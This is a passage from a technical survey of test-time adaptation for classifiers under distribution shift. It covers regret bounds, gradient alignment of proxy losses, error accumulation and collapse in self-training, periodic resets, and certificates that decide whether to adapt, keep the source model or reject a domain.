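With a coarse resolution, the bound on the share of bad steps is informative only for a very loose target. A finer resolution allows a stricter target, but the pieces are then too short for the model to recover, which makes the bound vacuous.

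A model at the proxy's minimum before an abrupt jump would also meet the target afterwards without adapting. A jump of size $J$ requires a resolution of at least $2J$, and hence a target above $2\Lambda J$, but by Zhou and colleagues' inequalities, the jump raises a fixed model's excess risk by at most $2\Lambda J$. If the domain is constant between jumps, the approximation is unnecessary, and the count of bad steps holds without this restriction on the target.

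The theorem also assumes that the algorithm recovers within each piece. The upper bound on recovery time doesn't prove this, because the bound applies to a domain that stays fixed after the shift, while the real domain keeps changing within each piece. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that they assume this recovery instead of deriving it.

### Why persistent drift gives a linear regret bound

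If the excess risk is between 0 and $M$, learnability implies a bound on dynamic regret. A step within the target adds at most $\epsilon$, and any other step adds at most $M$, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le T(\epsilon+M\rho).$$

If the domain moves by $v$ at every step, however long the stream, the resolution must be at least $2v$, so $\epsilon$ must stay above $2\Lambda v$. The first term therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound on average regret never falls to zero.

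Zhou and colleagues conclude that persistent shifts force linear regret. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it is only an upper bound and the real regret could be lower. (For label shift, a separate lower bound does show that regret is roughly linear in the worst case when the class proportions keep moving at a constant rate.)

When a fixed total movement $V_T$ is spread over a longer stream, the resolution and the target can both shrink. Zhou and colleagues obtain sublinear regret here by assuming that recovery time is bounded, but their lower bound for an unbiased proxy implies that recovery time grows as the target shrinks. Replacing this assumption with their upper bound on recovery time, and choosing $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to balance the terms, gives an average regret of order $(V_T/T)^{1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. This rate is slower than the $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$ rate for label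 shift and requires $\zeta=0$.

### Measured alignment

To test the alignment assumption on real networks, Zhou and colleagues ran Tent on three sets of corrupted photographs and used the labels to compute

$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{\langle\nabla\text{entropy},\nabla\text{cross-entropy}\rangle}{\|\nabla\text{cross-entropy}\|^2}.$$

In the two-input example, this is 0.48 under the labelling where Tent's step helped and −0.08 under the one where it did harm. The table gives averages over 15 corruptions. In the last three rows, the images arrive in a correlated order, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger correlation.

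| Stream | Measured alignment $\tilde\alpha$ | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions where Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | +0.066 | +23.0 | 15 of 15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | +0.705 | +14.1 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C | +0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, $\beta=0.1$ | +0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, $\beta=0.01$ | +0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, $\beta=0.001$ | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

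Zhou and colleagues say that stronger alignment goes with larger gains, which is true on ImageNet-C but not across datasets, since CIFAR-10-C has the weakest alignment and the largest gain. One reason may be that $\tilde\alpha$ depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. If the cross-entropy gradient is ten times as long as the entropy gradient, $\tilde\alpha$ can't exceed 0.1 even when the two point in the same direction.

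Much of the gain may also come from recomputing the normalisation statistics rather than from gradient updates. In Tent's original CIFAR-10-C experiment, recomputing them accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 points by which the error fell. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) therefore uses this step as a separate, gradient-free baseline for judging Tent. Zhou and colleagues report only Tent's total gain.

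These positive averages suggest that the gradients usually agree, but they don't verify the assumption, which requires the inequality to hold at every point in the neighbourhood. The experiment also doesn't estimate $\zeta$, $\mu$ or the neighbourhood's radius. The average is positive even at $\beta=0.01$, where Tent failed to improve accuracy on three corruptions.

The reversal at $\beta=0.001$ is the clearest evidence that alignment matters, but the theory doesn't predict it. In the theory, correlation only makes the gradients noisier, which reduces the effective batch size and slows recovery. But in the experiment, it changed the average direction of the proxy gradient relative to the true one, possibly because correlated batches have unusual class proportions. Taking more steps doesn't help when the direction is wrong, and over a long run it can lead to collapse.

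### Proxies that provably point the right way

For some problems, the structure of the data guarantees a good proxy. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, give an example in which the task is to remove noise from a signal. The signal varies in only $d$ of $n$ directions, which the model has learned in training, and has variance 1 in each. The noise has variance $s^2$ in all $n$. The denoiser keeps the $d$ signal directions and multiplies them by a factor $a$. Its risk is

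$$d\,\big[(1-a)^2+a^2s^2\big],$$

which is lowest at $a=1/(1+s^2)$. If the noise variance was 0.25 in training, the model learned $a=0.8$. If it rises to 1, the best factor is 0.5, which would reduce the risk from $0.68d$ to $0.50d$.

The other $n-d$ directions contain only noise, so the system can measure the new noise level there without a clean signal. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues use this to build a proxy whose expected value equals the true risk plus a constant. The expected proxy and the true risk therefore have the same gradient, with $\alpha=1$ and $\zeta=0$, and minimising the proxy gives the best factor. The researchers note that this proxy is designed for a change in noise variance and won't work for other shifts.

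They also tested a related idea on magnetic resonance imaging, where a network reconstructs an image from incomplete measurements. The proxy is how closely the reconstruction agrees with those measurements. A network trained on knees scored 0.852 for image similarity on brains, compared with 0.919 for one trained on brains. Training the knee network on both the supervised loss and the proxy, then adapting it to each scan, raised the score to 0.923. The joint training was essential, since adapting a network trained only on the supervised loss lowered its score from 0.683 to 0.613 on knee scans from another hospital. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues note that a measurement contains a lot of information about the image, whereas in classification there is no information about the label, so adapting may be much harder.

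There is a classification result for two round Gaussian clusters, centred at $m$ and $-m$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, study a linear classifier with weights $w$ whose prediction is the sign of $w\cdot x$. A conjugate pseudo-label is a soft label derived from the training loss. For squared loss, it is the score $w\cdot x$ itself, and the proxy becomes $-\tfrac12(w\cdot x)^2$. The average gradient step is

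$$w \leftarrow \big[(1+\eta\sigma^2)I+\eta\,mm^\top\big]w.$$

In an average step, the part of $w$ along $m$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta(\sigma^2+\|m\|^2)$ and the rest by $1+\eta\sigma^2$, so $w$ turns towards $m$, the best direction. Suppose $\|m\|=2$, $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and the source model starts 60 degrees from $m$, with an error of 15.9%. Five average steps reduce the error to 3.0%, and the lowest possible error is 2.3%.

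The source model must start better than chance. If $w$ is more than 90 degrees from $m$, the same updates turn it towards $-m$, where the classifier gets almost everything wrong. Larger weights always lower the proxy, so it has no minimum. The recovery-time theorems exclude this case, but this proof covers it.

Wang and Wibisono show that hard pseudo-labels with squared loss may never reach the best direction. Their counterexample has no noise, so every input is exactly $m$ or $-m$. The updates change only the part of $w$ along $m$, which settles at a finite value. Any $w$ within 90 degrees of $m$ classifies these inputs perfectly, so $w$ can miss the best direction without making any errors. With logistic or exponential loss, both kinds of pseudo-label reach the best direction, but more slowly.

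Other guarantees use labels at test time. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) concerns models that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. Niu and colleagues describe an analysis of linear transformers in which the benefit of test-time training depends on how well pretraining matches the new task. A system with labelled examples from the new domain can estimate the true gradient directly, so such results don't show that an unlabelled proxy is aligned with that gradient.

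## How errors accumulate on long and recurring streams

The recovery-time results describe how a model settles after a shift, but a deployed model may keep updating for hundreds of thousands of batches. Each update uses labels that earlier updates have influenced. When the model mislabels some inputs, training on them moves the decision boundary, which can cause more mislabeling. Errors can grow exponentially this way in self-training on a gradual shift, but the feedback can continue even without a new domain.

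### The feedback loop

Many methods try to slow this loop by keeping two copies of the model. The teacher labels the inputs and the student trains on those labels. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n.$$

With the usual $\beta=0.999$, a single bad student update has a thousandth of its full effect on the teacher. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each student update into the step that true labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. As the teacher absorbs these errors, its labels get worse, which makes the next errors larger. Averaging slows this process, but the formula has no term that pulls the teacher back towards the source model. CoTTA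 did better with $\beta=0.9999$ than with a fixed teacher over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, but much worse after 100 passes.

Freezing the teacher breaks the feedback loop, because the student's mistakes can no longer affect the labels it later trains on. With only CoTTA's training loss, accuracy over 20 passes was 7.9% with an averaged teacher and 31.3% with a frozen one, compared with 18.0% for the frozen source model. But a frozen teacher also limits what the student can learn. The full CoTTA method reached 52.8% on the same stream, and 35.4% when its teacher was frozen.

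In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) isolated the feedback loop in language models that train on text they write. Over 128,000 tokens, keeping these updates raised a small model's loss on human-written text by 3.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) relative to discarding them. The increase was only 0.05 nats when a frozen copy wrote the text and a separate model trained on it. Since that model also trained on machine-written text, nearly all of the damage came from the feedback loop. A classifier's feedback loop is weaker because the classifier generates only the labels, not the inputs.

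Entropy minimisation has no explicit pseudo-labels, but it can reinforce a mistake in the same way. *CAMA* (2026), a paper on adapting image-and-text models, has a short proof for a batch in which the model ranks the same class first for every input. The entropy of a prediction is at least $-\log(\max_k p_k)$, so the leading class has probability at least $e^{-H}$. Averaging over the batch and applying Jensen's inequality gives

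$$\bar p_{k^*} \ge e^{-\bar H},$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy and $\bar p_{k^*}$ the average probability of the leading class. At an average entropy of 0.1, that class has at least 90% of the probability, whether or not it is correct. The proof doesn't cover batches with several leading classes.

### A definition of collapse

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse formally. A model collapses if there is a non-empty set $S$ of classes that still occur, so that $\Pr(y_t\in S)>0$, but the probability of predicting any of them goes to zero:

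$$\Pr(\hat y_t\in S)\to 0.$$

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses "collapse" for any model whose accuracy falls below the frozen model's. A model that stops predicting a class with 1% of the inputs has collapsed by the formal definition, but not necessarily by this one, because it may still beat the frozen model on the other 99%.

### A two-cluster analysis

Hoang and colleagues analyse collapse in a model simple enough to solve. Inputs are single numbers from two Gaussian clusters with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and fixed class shares $p_0$ and $p_1$. The classifier starts with the correct means and gives each input the label of the more likely cluster. An input $x$ with pseudo-label 0 then moves the estimated mean of class 0:

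$$\hat\mu_0 \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat\mu_0+\alpha x.$$

This is the averaged teacher update, with $\alpha$ in place of $1-\beta$.

The analysis then introduces errors in one direction. At step $t$, a share $\epsilon_t$ of the inputs with pseudo-label 0 belong to class 1, but no class-0 input gets pseudo-label 1. (Hoang and colleagues call $\epsilon_t$ the false-negative rate, a term that usually means the share of *positives* labelled negative.) The share of all inputs with pseudo-label 0 is therefore $p_0/(1-\epsilon_t)$. For balanced classes, this is 56% when $\epsilon_t=0.1$ and 100% when $\epsilon_t=0.5$. The model collapses exactly when $\epsilon_t$ rises to $p_1$.

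The average input with pseudo-label 0 is at $(1-\epsilon_t)\mu_0+\epsilon_t\mu_1$, so the errors pull the estimated mean towards the other cluster. Let $D$ be the distance between the true means and $d_t$ the expected distance from $\hat\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$. The theorem is

$$d_t-d_{t-1}\le \alpha p_0\left(D-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right),$$

with equality while the estimated mean lies between the true ones. The mean keeps drifting towards the wrong cluster if

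$$\epsilon_t > 1-\frac{d_{t-1}}{D}.$$

With $\mu_0=0$, $\mu_1=2$ and balanced classes, $d=2$ at the start, so any positive error rate moves the mean. When the estimated mean reaches 0.5, $d$ is 1.5 and the drift continues only if more than 25% of the inputs labelled 0 are mislabelled. When the mean reaches 1, further drift would require more than 50% to be mislabelled, which is impossible, so the drift stops with one cluster covering all the data.

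A constant error rate therefore doesn't cause collapse. At 10%, the estimated mean approaches 0.2 but never reaches it, so the inequality holds at every step. Hoang and colleagues present the inequality as a condition for collapse and argue that it forces the error rate to keep rising. This case is a counterexample, so the rise to $p_1$ has to be a separate assumption.

The condition does not depend on the update rate $\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ slows the drift but does not prevent it, which fits what Sójka and colleagues found with slower teachers. The condition depends only on the ratio $d/D$, so for a given error rate, clusters that are close together are no more likely to merge than distant ones. In a real network, however, Hoang and colleagues find that similar classes merge first, and "deer" became the label for almost every animal. This is probably because similar classes have higher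 error rates, and the analysis takes error rates as given.

### Where the errors come from

Because the analysis imposes the error rate, it shows how wrong labels change the model, but not how the changed model feeds back to produce more wrong labels.

Adding that half can reverse the result. Suppose both clusters have standard deviation 1 and the classifier puts its threshold midway between its estimated means. If $\hat\mu_0$ has drifted to 0.5 and the other estimated mean is still 2, the threshold is 1.25. Positives make up 20% of the inputs below it, less than the 25% needed for further drift. These positives also lie near the threshold rather than around 2, so they raise the estimated mean less. The average input below the threshold is −0.03, so the next updates move $\hat\mu_0$ back towards zero.

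The simulation by Hoang and colleagues is consistent with this. Their classifier stayed accurate without imposed errors but collapsed into a single cluster when they flipped 10% of the correct positive pseudo-labels at each step. In this model, the classifier collapses only if something outside the loop keeps adding errors. On a real stream, a severe domain shift or batches dominated by a few classes could do this, but the analysis includes neither because it keeps the domain and class proportions fixed.

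### Twenty visits to the same domains

Hoang and colleagues tested whether real networks deteriorate by running models through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 20 times in the same order, with images of the same few classes arriving together. They compared existing methods with their own, PeTTA, and ran the same test on ImageNet-C. RoTTA is a teacher–student method that keeps a small, class-balanced memory of recent images. TRIBE and ROID are other methods for changing streams. The table gives percentage error rates.

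| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | Visit 7 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 7 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 46.2 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 73.5 | 99.9 |
| ROID | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 59.8 | 60.2 |

On the first visit, RoTTA made little more than half as many errors as the frozen model on CIFAR-10-C. By the seventh visit, it made more errors than the frozen model on both datasets. A single-pass test would not have shown this decline. Shuffling the corruptions before each visit produced the same rise in errors. PeTTA stayed stable throughout, although TRIBE was more accurate on CIFAR-10-C for all 20 visits.

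A frozen model has the same risk each time a domain returns, but an adapting model's risk can differ because the model has changed since the last visit. RoTTA's average error nearly tripled between the first and twentieth visits to a corruption, although the distance between the two visits was zero and the labelling rule did not change. The bounds for future domains that resemble earlier ones don't rule this out, because they compare a single classifier's errors on two domains.

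Recurrence doesn't always do harm. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* includes a stream of 256 batches in which two corruptions returned after 160 batches of other kinds. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned, though this stream is far shorter than those on which RoTTA failed. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) distinguishes streams whose domains return in a fixed cycle from those whose domains return unpredictably, which are harder to prepare for.

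### Staying near the source model

One defence is a penalty $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_1\|^2$ on distance from the source weights. If the proxy loss $\psi$ is never negative and the update finds the exact minimum of the penalised loss, then

$$\|\theta-\theta_1\|\le\sqrt{\psi(\theta_1)/\lambda},$$

because staying at $\theta_1$ would cost only $\psi(\theta_1)$. If the true loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, the harm is at most $G$ times this. In a deep network $G$ may be very large, and one gradient step per batch doesn't find the exact minimum, so the penalty gives no useful bound in practice. A larger $\lambda$ tightens the limit but also prevents useful adaptation.

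PeTTA tracks how far the average features of the inputs assigned to each class have moved from the source averages. As this distance grows, it strengthens the penalty and slows the teacher's updates. Another loss term keeps its predicted probabilities close to those of the frozen source model. In Hoang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, a fixed penalty alone lowered the average error only from 42.6% to 42.0%. The prediction term alone lowered it to 25.4%, and the full method to 22.8%. Limiting changes in the predictions is also closer to a guarantee, because the adapted model's error rate can exceed the source model's by at most the rate at which their predictions disagree.

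Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation can't rigorously rule out accumulating errors. They report 36% accuracy for PeTTA on the long CCC benchmark, in settings where the frozen model is about 17% accurate. In later tests, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured 23%, and Sójka and colleagues measured 13%, which is below the frozen model's accuracy.

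### Balancing the classes

A balanced memory deals with batches dominated by a few classes by storing recent images, keeping similar numbers from each class and using the stored mixture for training. But it has to sort the images by predicted class, so if the model stops predicting "cat", the memory has no images labelled "cat", even while cats keep arriving. RoTTA failed despite having such a memory.

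Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, balance the labels instead of the images. Their method, SCALAR, keeps a window of recent predictions (1,024 on ImageNet-C) and rescales the class probabilities until their average matches a chosen mixture, which by default gives every class an equal share. This can restore a class that the model has nearly stopped predicting, because the rescaling raises even small probabilities.

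The SCALAR experiments used streams in which 50 of 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images. With fast updates, the unmodified method had an average error of 86.8% and collapsed in two of three runs. SCALAR lowered the error to 48.1% with equal class shares and to 46.1% with the true class shares. With slow updates, the unmodified method was already stable, and SCALAR with equal shares raised its error from 47.5% to 49.1%. SCALAR controls how often each label appears in training, but labels in the right proportions can still be attached to the wrong images.

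### Periodic resets

Press and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, resetting the model to its source weights at fixed intervals. Their method, RDumb, minimises entropy on selected inputs and resets every 1,000 batches of 64 images. They also built CCC, a benchmark of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually fades into the next while the difficulty for a frozen model stays constant. The table gives percentage accuracy on CCC's three difficulty levels.

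| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA (penalty towards source weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Recomputing the statistics carries nothing between batches, so it can't accumulate errors. It beat both Tent and CoTTA. EATA was the only earlier gradient-based method to stay above the frozen model at every level. But with a vision transformer in place of the usual network, EATA also fell below the frozen model on the medium level, at 38.5% against 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

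Resets work here because the model learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. In tests on single corruptions, the method underlying RDumb reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches. The reset interval matters only moderately on such streams. Accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

Hoang and colleagues report weaker results for resets, but in their main comparison they reset the model after every 1,000 images, or about 16 batches of 64. The error on CIFAR-10-C was 31.9%. Resetting once per cycle of 150,000 images lowered it to 24.8%, much closer to PeTTA's 22.8%, though an operator wouldn't normally know the length of the cycle.

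More recent methods reset the model when its predictions change in certain ways. Lim and colleagues reset when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they recently were, and they reset only the layers nearest the output. On the hard level of CCC, ROID reached 22.2% accuracy with this method, compared with 15.4% with fixed resets and 12.5% with none. When corruptions lasted for unpredictable periods, fixed resets reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when entropy or the predicted distribution changes, and it gained 2 to 3 points over RDumb on the medium level. These triggers are label-free alarms, and a genuine change in class proportions can set them off.

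A full reset also erases useful learning. In Lim and colleagues' test with four severe corruptions, ROID with fixed resets was 35.6% accurate on the first visit and 35.8% on the twentieth. With selective resets, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. Luo and colleagues found that frequent resets removed most of the damage from self-generated text but kept only 44% of the benefit of adapting to real text. The method in *Learn Faster and Remember More* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) stores earlier versions of the model and merges some of them back in when a sudden rise in the training loss suggests a new domain. This keeps knowledge of earlier domains, but a stored version may already contain accumulated errors.

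### What a reset bounds

If the model resets every $m$ batches, its weights never depend on more than the last $m$ batches. Errors from one interval can't reach the next, and a collapse lasts at most until the next reset. Suppose someone can also prove that, starting from the source model, the excess risk relative to the frozen model is at most $b_k$ after $k$ updates on any domain in the stream. The average excess risk over complete intervals is then at most

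$$\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}b_k,$$

however long the stream runs. Resets thus turn a guarantee for a short run into one for an unlimited run, but they don't supply the short-run guarantee.

A model that resets every 1,000 batches but collapses after 400 is useless 60% of the time. Resets also don't ensure that adapting beats doing nothing. With one small transformer on the hard level of CCC, Press and colleagues measured 8.0% accuracy for RDumb, which resets periodically, and 9.3% for the frozen model.

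A reset can even cause the failure. In the earlier example of rotating clusters, self-training succeeds by following the clusters in small steps. If the system resets to the source model after the clusters have rotated 120 degrees, they have already crossed that model's boundary, and it gets every label wrong. Self-training then follows the clusters with the labels reversed.

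## Certificates that decide whether to adapt, keep the old model or refuse

Periodic resets limit how long a bad update can last, but because they run on a schedule, they discard good updates too. A certificate is a bound that the system computes before it acts, using labelled source data and unlabelled inputs from the new domain. The system deploys an update, or answers at all, only if the bound is good enough. This requires access to labelled source data, whereas many test-time systems keep only the source model.

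### Bounding the difference between two models

Ariq and colleagues compare a candidate update $h$ with a baseline $h_0$, such as the frozen model, by bounding the excess risk

$$D_P(h) = R_P(h) - R_P(h_0).$$

Bounding each model's risk separately and comparing the bounds can overstate the possible increase in risk from switching models, because it ignores that two models often do badly on the same inputs. Suppose there are two possible inputs. The baseline has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 on them, and the candidate has losses of 0.1 and 0.7. The candidate's risk is 0.1 lower however often each input occurs. But the candidate's highest possible risk is 0.7 and the baseline's lowest is 0.2, so separate bounds would allow for an increase of 0.5.

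To bound the excess risk on the new domain $P_t$, let $f(x)$ be the candidate's expected loss on input $x$ minus the baseline's, using the source domain's label probabilities. Let $f_t(x)$ be the same difference with the new domain's label probabilities. Then

$$D_{P_t}(h) = D_{P_0}(h) + \big(\mathbb E_{P_t}f-\mathbb E_{P_0}f\big) + \mathbb E_{P_t}[f_t-f].$$

The terms on the right are the excess risk on the source, the effect of the change in inputs, and the effect of any change in labelling.

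One of the paper's experiments has a single binary input, which equals the label 98% of the time in both domains. The input is 1 in 20% of source cases and 80% of target cases. The baseline always answers 0 and the candidate always answers 1. On the source, the baseline errs 21.2% of the time and the candidate 78.8%, so the candidate's excess risk is +0.576. On the target these error rates swap, so its true excess risk is −0.576.

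The system estimates the source term from $n$ labelled examples. It may have chosen the candidate using the same examples, which would bias an ordinary estimate. A PAC-Bayes bound allows for this by charging for how far the choice departs from a prior $\pi$, a distribution over models that the operator fixes in advance. If $\rho$ is the distribution over models after the choice, the bound is

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat q\,\|\,q) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}, \qquad q=\frac{1+D_{P_0}}{2}.$$

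Here $\hat q$ is the sample estimate of $q$, and kl measures the difference between two coins with those probabilities. With two candidate models and equal prior weights, choosing one gives $\mathrm{KL}=\log 2$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.025$, the right-hand side is 0.00097. With the measured $\hat q$ of about 0.788, the bound limits $q$ to at most about 0.806, so the source excess risk is at most about 0.61.

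### Why the direction of the shift matters

For the change in inputs, Ariq and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. Functions built from the kernel have a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The MMD is the largest difference in average value between two domains for any such function $g$ with norm at most 1:

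$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\|g\|\le1}\big(\mathbb E_P\,g-\mathbb E_Q\,g\big).$$

If there are finitely many inputs, and the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise, this is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of frequencies. In the example, the frequencies are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so the distance is 0.849.

Suppose $f$ equals a constant plus a function $g$ with norm at most $B$, apart from an error of at most $a$ at each input. If $\nu$ limits the effect of changed labels, then

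$$D_{P_t}(h) \le D_{P_0}(h) + B\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(P_0,P_t) + 2a + \nu.$$

In the example, $f$ is +0.96 when the input is 0 and −0.96 when it is 1. Its norm is 1.358, so the MMD term is 1.358 × 0.849 = 1.152. This bound uses only the size of the shift and so assumes that the shift hurts the candidate as much as possible. Here the shift helps the candidate, because the input is more often 1. The directional certificate estimates the signed change in the average of $g$ and adds an allowance for sampling error. The table gives average results with 10,000 inputs or examples in each sample.

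| | Distance only | With direction |
|---|---|---|
| Source term | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Term for the change in inputs | 1.205 | −1.099 |
| Term for changed labels | 0 | 0 |
| Bound on excess risk | 1.817 | −0.486 |
| True excess risk | −0.576 | −0.576 |
| Updates accepted in 1,000 runs | 0 | 1,000 |

Neither certificate accepted the update in control runs where it was harmful or made no difference.

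More data would not help the distance-only bound. An MMD is never negative, so the bound can't fall below the candidate's excess risk on the source, and a model that does worse than the baseline on the source can never pass. This rules out most of the updates that test-time adaptation would produce, because the frozen model was trained on the source.

The directional certificate also loses some power by starting from the source. When the label probabilities are known and unchanged, an operator can average $f$ directly over the target inputs, which gives 0.2 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.96 = −0.576. With samples of 500, a bound based on this average accepted the good update in 84% of runs, compared with 3% for the directional certificate.

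### Labels, and results on real data

The term for changed labels was zero in the table because the experiment specified the label probabilities. An operator can't estimate this term from unlabelled inputs, so they must either assume a limit on it or measure it with target labels. Only inputs on which the two models disagree contribute to it. In one test, Ariq and colleagues changed the labels only where the models agreed, so the true effect was zero. With 2,000 target labels, the allowance for changed labels was 1.18 when it covered all inputs and 0.035 when it covered only those on which the models disagreed.

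Collecting such labels may require screening many inputs if disagreements are rare. When the models disagreed on 1% of inputs, finding 2,000 disagreements to label meant screening about 200,000.

The certificate was much less useful on real data. Ariq and colleagues used Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map measurements. They grouped its inputs into 8 or 32 cells and tested models on areas other than the training area. Adapting every time raised the average error by up to 2.75 percentage points in the planned tests and 5.66 in an exploratory one. The certificate prevented this harm by rejecting every update, but never adapting would have done the same. Rejecting every update also missed some small gains, the largest averaging 0.77 points.

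Ariq and colleagues also tested the procedure on Tent with corrupted photographs, after grouping the network's features into 32 clusters. It rejected Tent's update in all 36 runs, although Tent had lowered the average error from 30.8% to 13.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 85.7% to 67.0% on ImageNet-C. With the strongest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, Tent reduced the error by 46.5 points, while the bound allowed an increase of 88.6 points. The procedure also wasn't a valid certificate here, because the corruptions changed the label probabilities within clusters and the adapted network could give different answers within one cluster. They say that useful certificates for unrestricted neural networks remain an open problem.

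If the PAC-Bayes prior is a Gaussian distribution over a neural network's weights, the bound's complexity term is infinite for any single exact set of weights. The bound therefore has to cover a network with random noise in its weights, and the complexity term grows with the squared distance that adaptation moves the weights.

### Bounds and gates that work on networks

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtain informative bounds for deep networks by making a stronger assumption about the labels. They train a second classifier, a critic that is linear in the network's features or outputs, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic's disagreement rate on target inputs minus its rate on source inputs estimates how much the model's error could have risen.

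Suppose the model errs on 8% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, the sampling allowance is 2.7 points, so the bound is 8 + (25 − 3) + 2.7 = 32.7%.

The bound is valid if the true labels don't produce a larger difference than the critic does. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound, hence the "almost" in the title. The assumption fails when the labels change but the inputs stay the same, because every critic then has a difference of zero. On the image benchmarks that Rosenfeld and Garg tested, however, the bound held almost every time, even when accuracy dropped by up to 70%.

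The result also depends on training the critic well. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that a poor training loss can underestimate the disagreement, so the bound looks tighter but may be false. Like any bound on absolute error, the bound can support a decision to refuse but not a choice between the adapted and frozen models.

Some systems decide using a score with no proof behind it. *Adapting Without Gradients* (Khazem and Mohamed Serouis, 2026) leaves the network frozen and shifts its stored description of each class to fit the new batch. To check the fit, the method undoes the shift for the batch's confidently classified inputs and measures how far the average of each predicted class still lies from its source average. The score is the largest of these distances divided by the smallest gap between source classes. If the score is above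 a threshold, the system uses the frozen model's predictions. Across 307 test settings, always shifting the classes lowered accuracy by 3.35 points on average, while using the score to decide raised it by 1.69. The score was above 3.9 in every setting where shifting lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, but also in some where shifting did no harm.

The same score failed as a gate for Tent. It accepted 4.3% of Tent's updates and kept only 0.6% of the available gain. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis explain that the score describes the frozen network's features, which Tent's updates change.

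### Refusing a whole domain

If no available model has an acceptable guarantee, the system can refuse to answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects the target domain or accepts it and returns a classifier. The definition has two requirements:

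- **Soundness:** with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner accepts, the classifier's target error is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the definition by always refusing. But completeness doesn't require the learner to accept a domain whose inputs have changed, even if the change is small and harmless. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a "tolerant" version of the definition, in which the learner must also accept small shifts.

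The simplest form of soundness assumes that a single classifier in the chosen class labels both domains without error. If none does, the error bound becomes a constant times the joint error $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$. The constant can be large. In one general result from Klivans and colleagues it is 32, so the bound is vacuous once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3%.

Stavropoulos obtains a smaller limit with a quantity that needs no target labels:

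$$M(h)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\big(\Pr_{P_t}[h(x)\ne f(x)]-R_{P_0}(f)\big).$$

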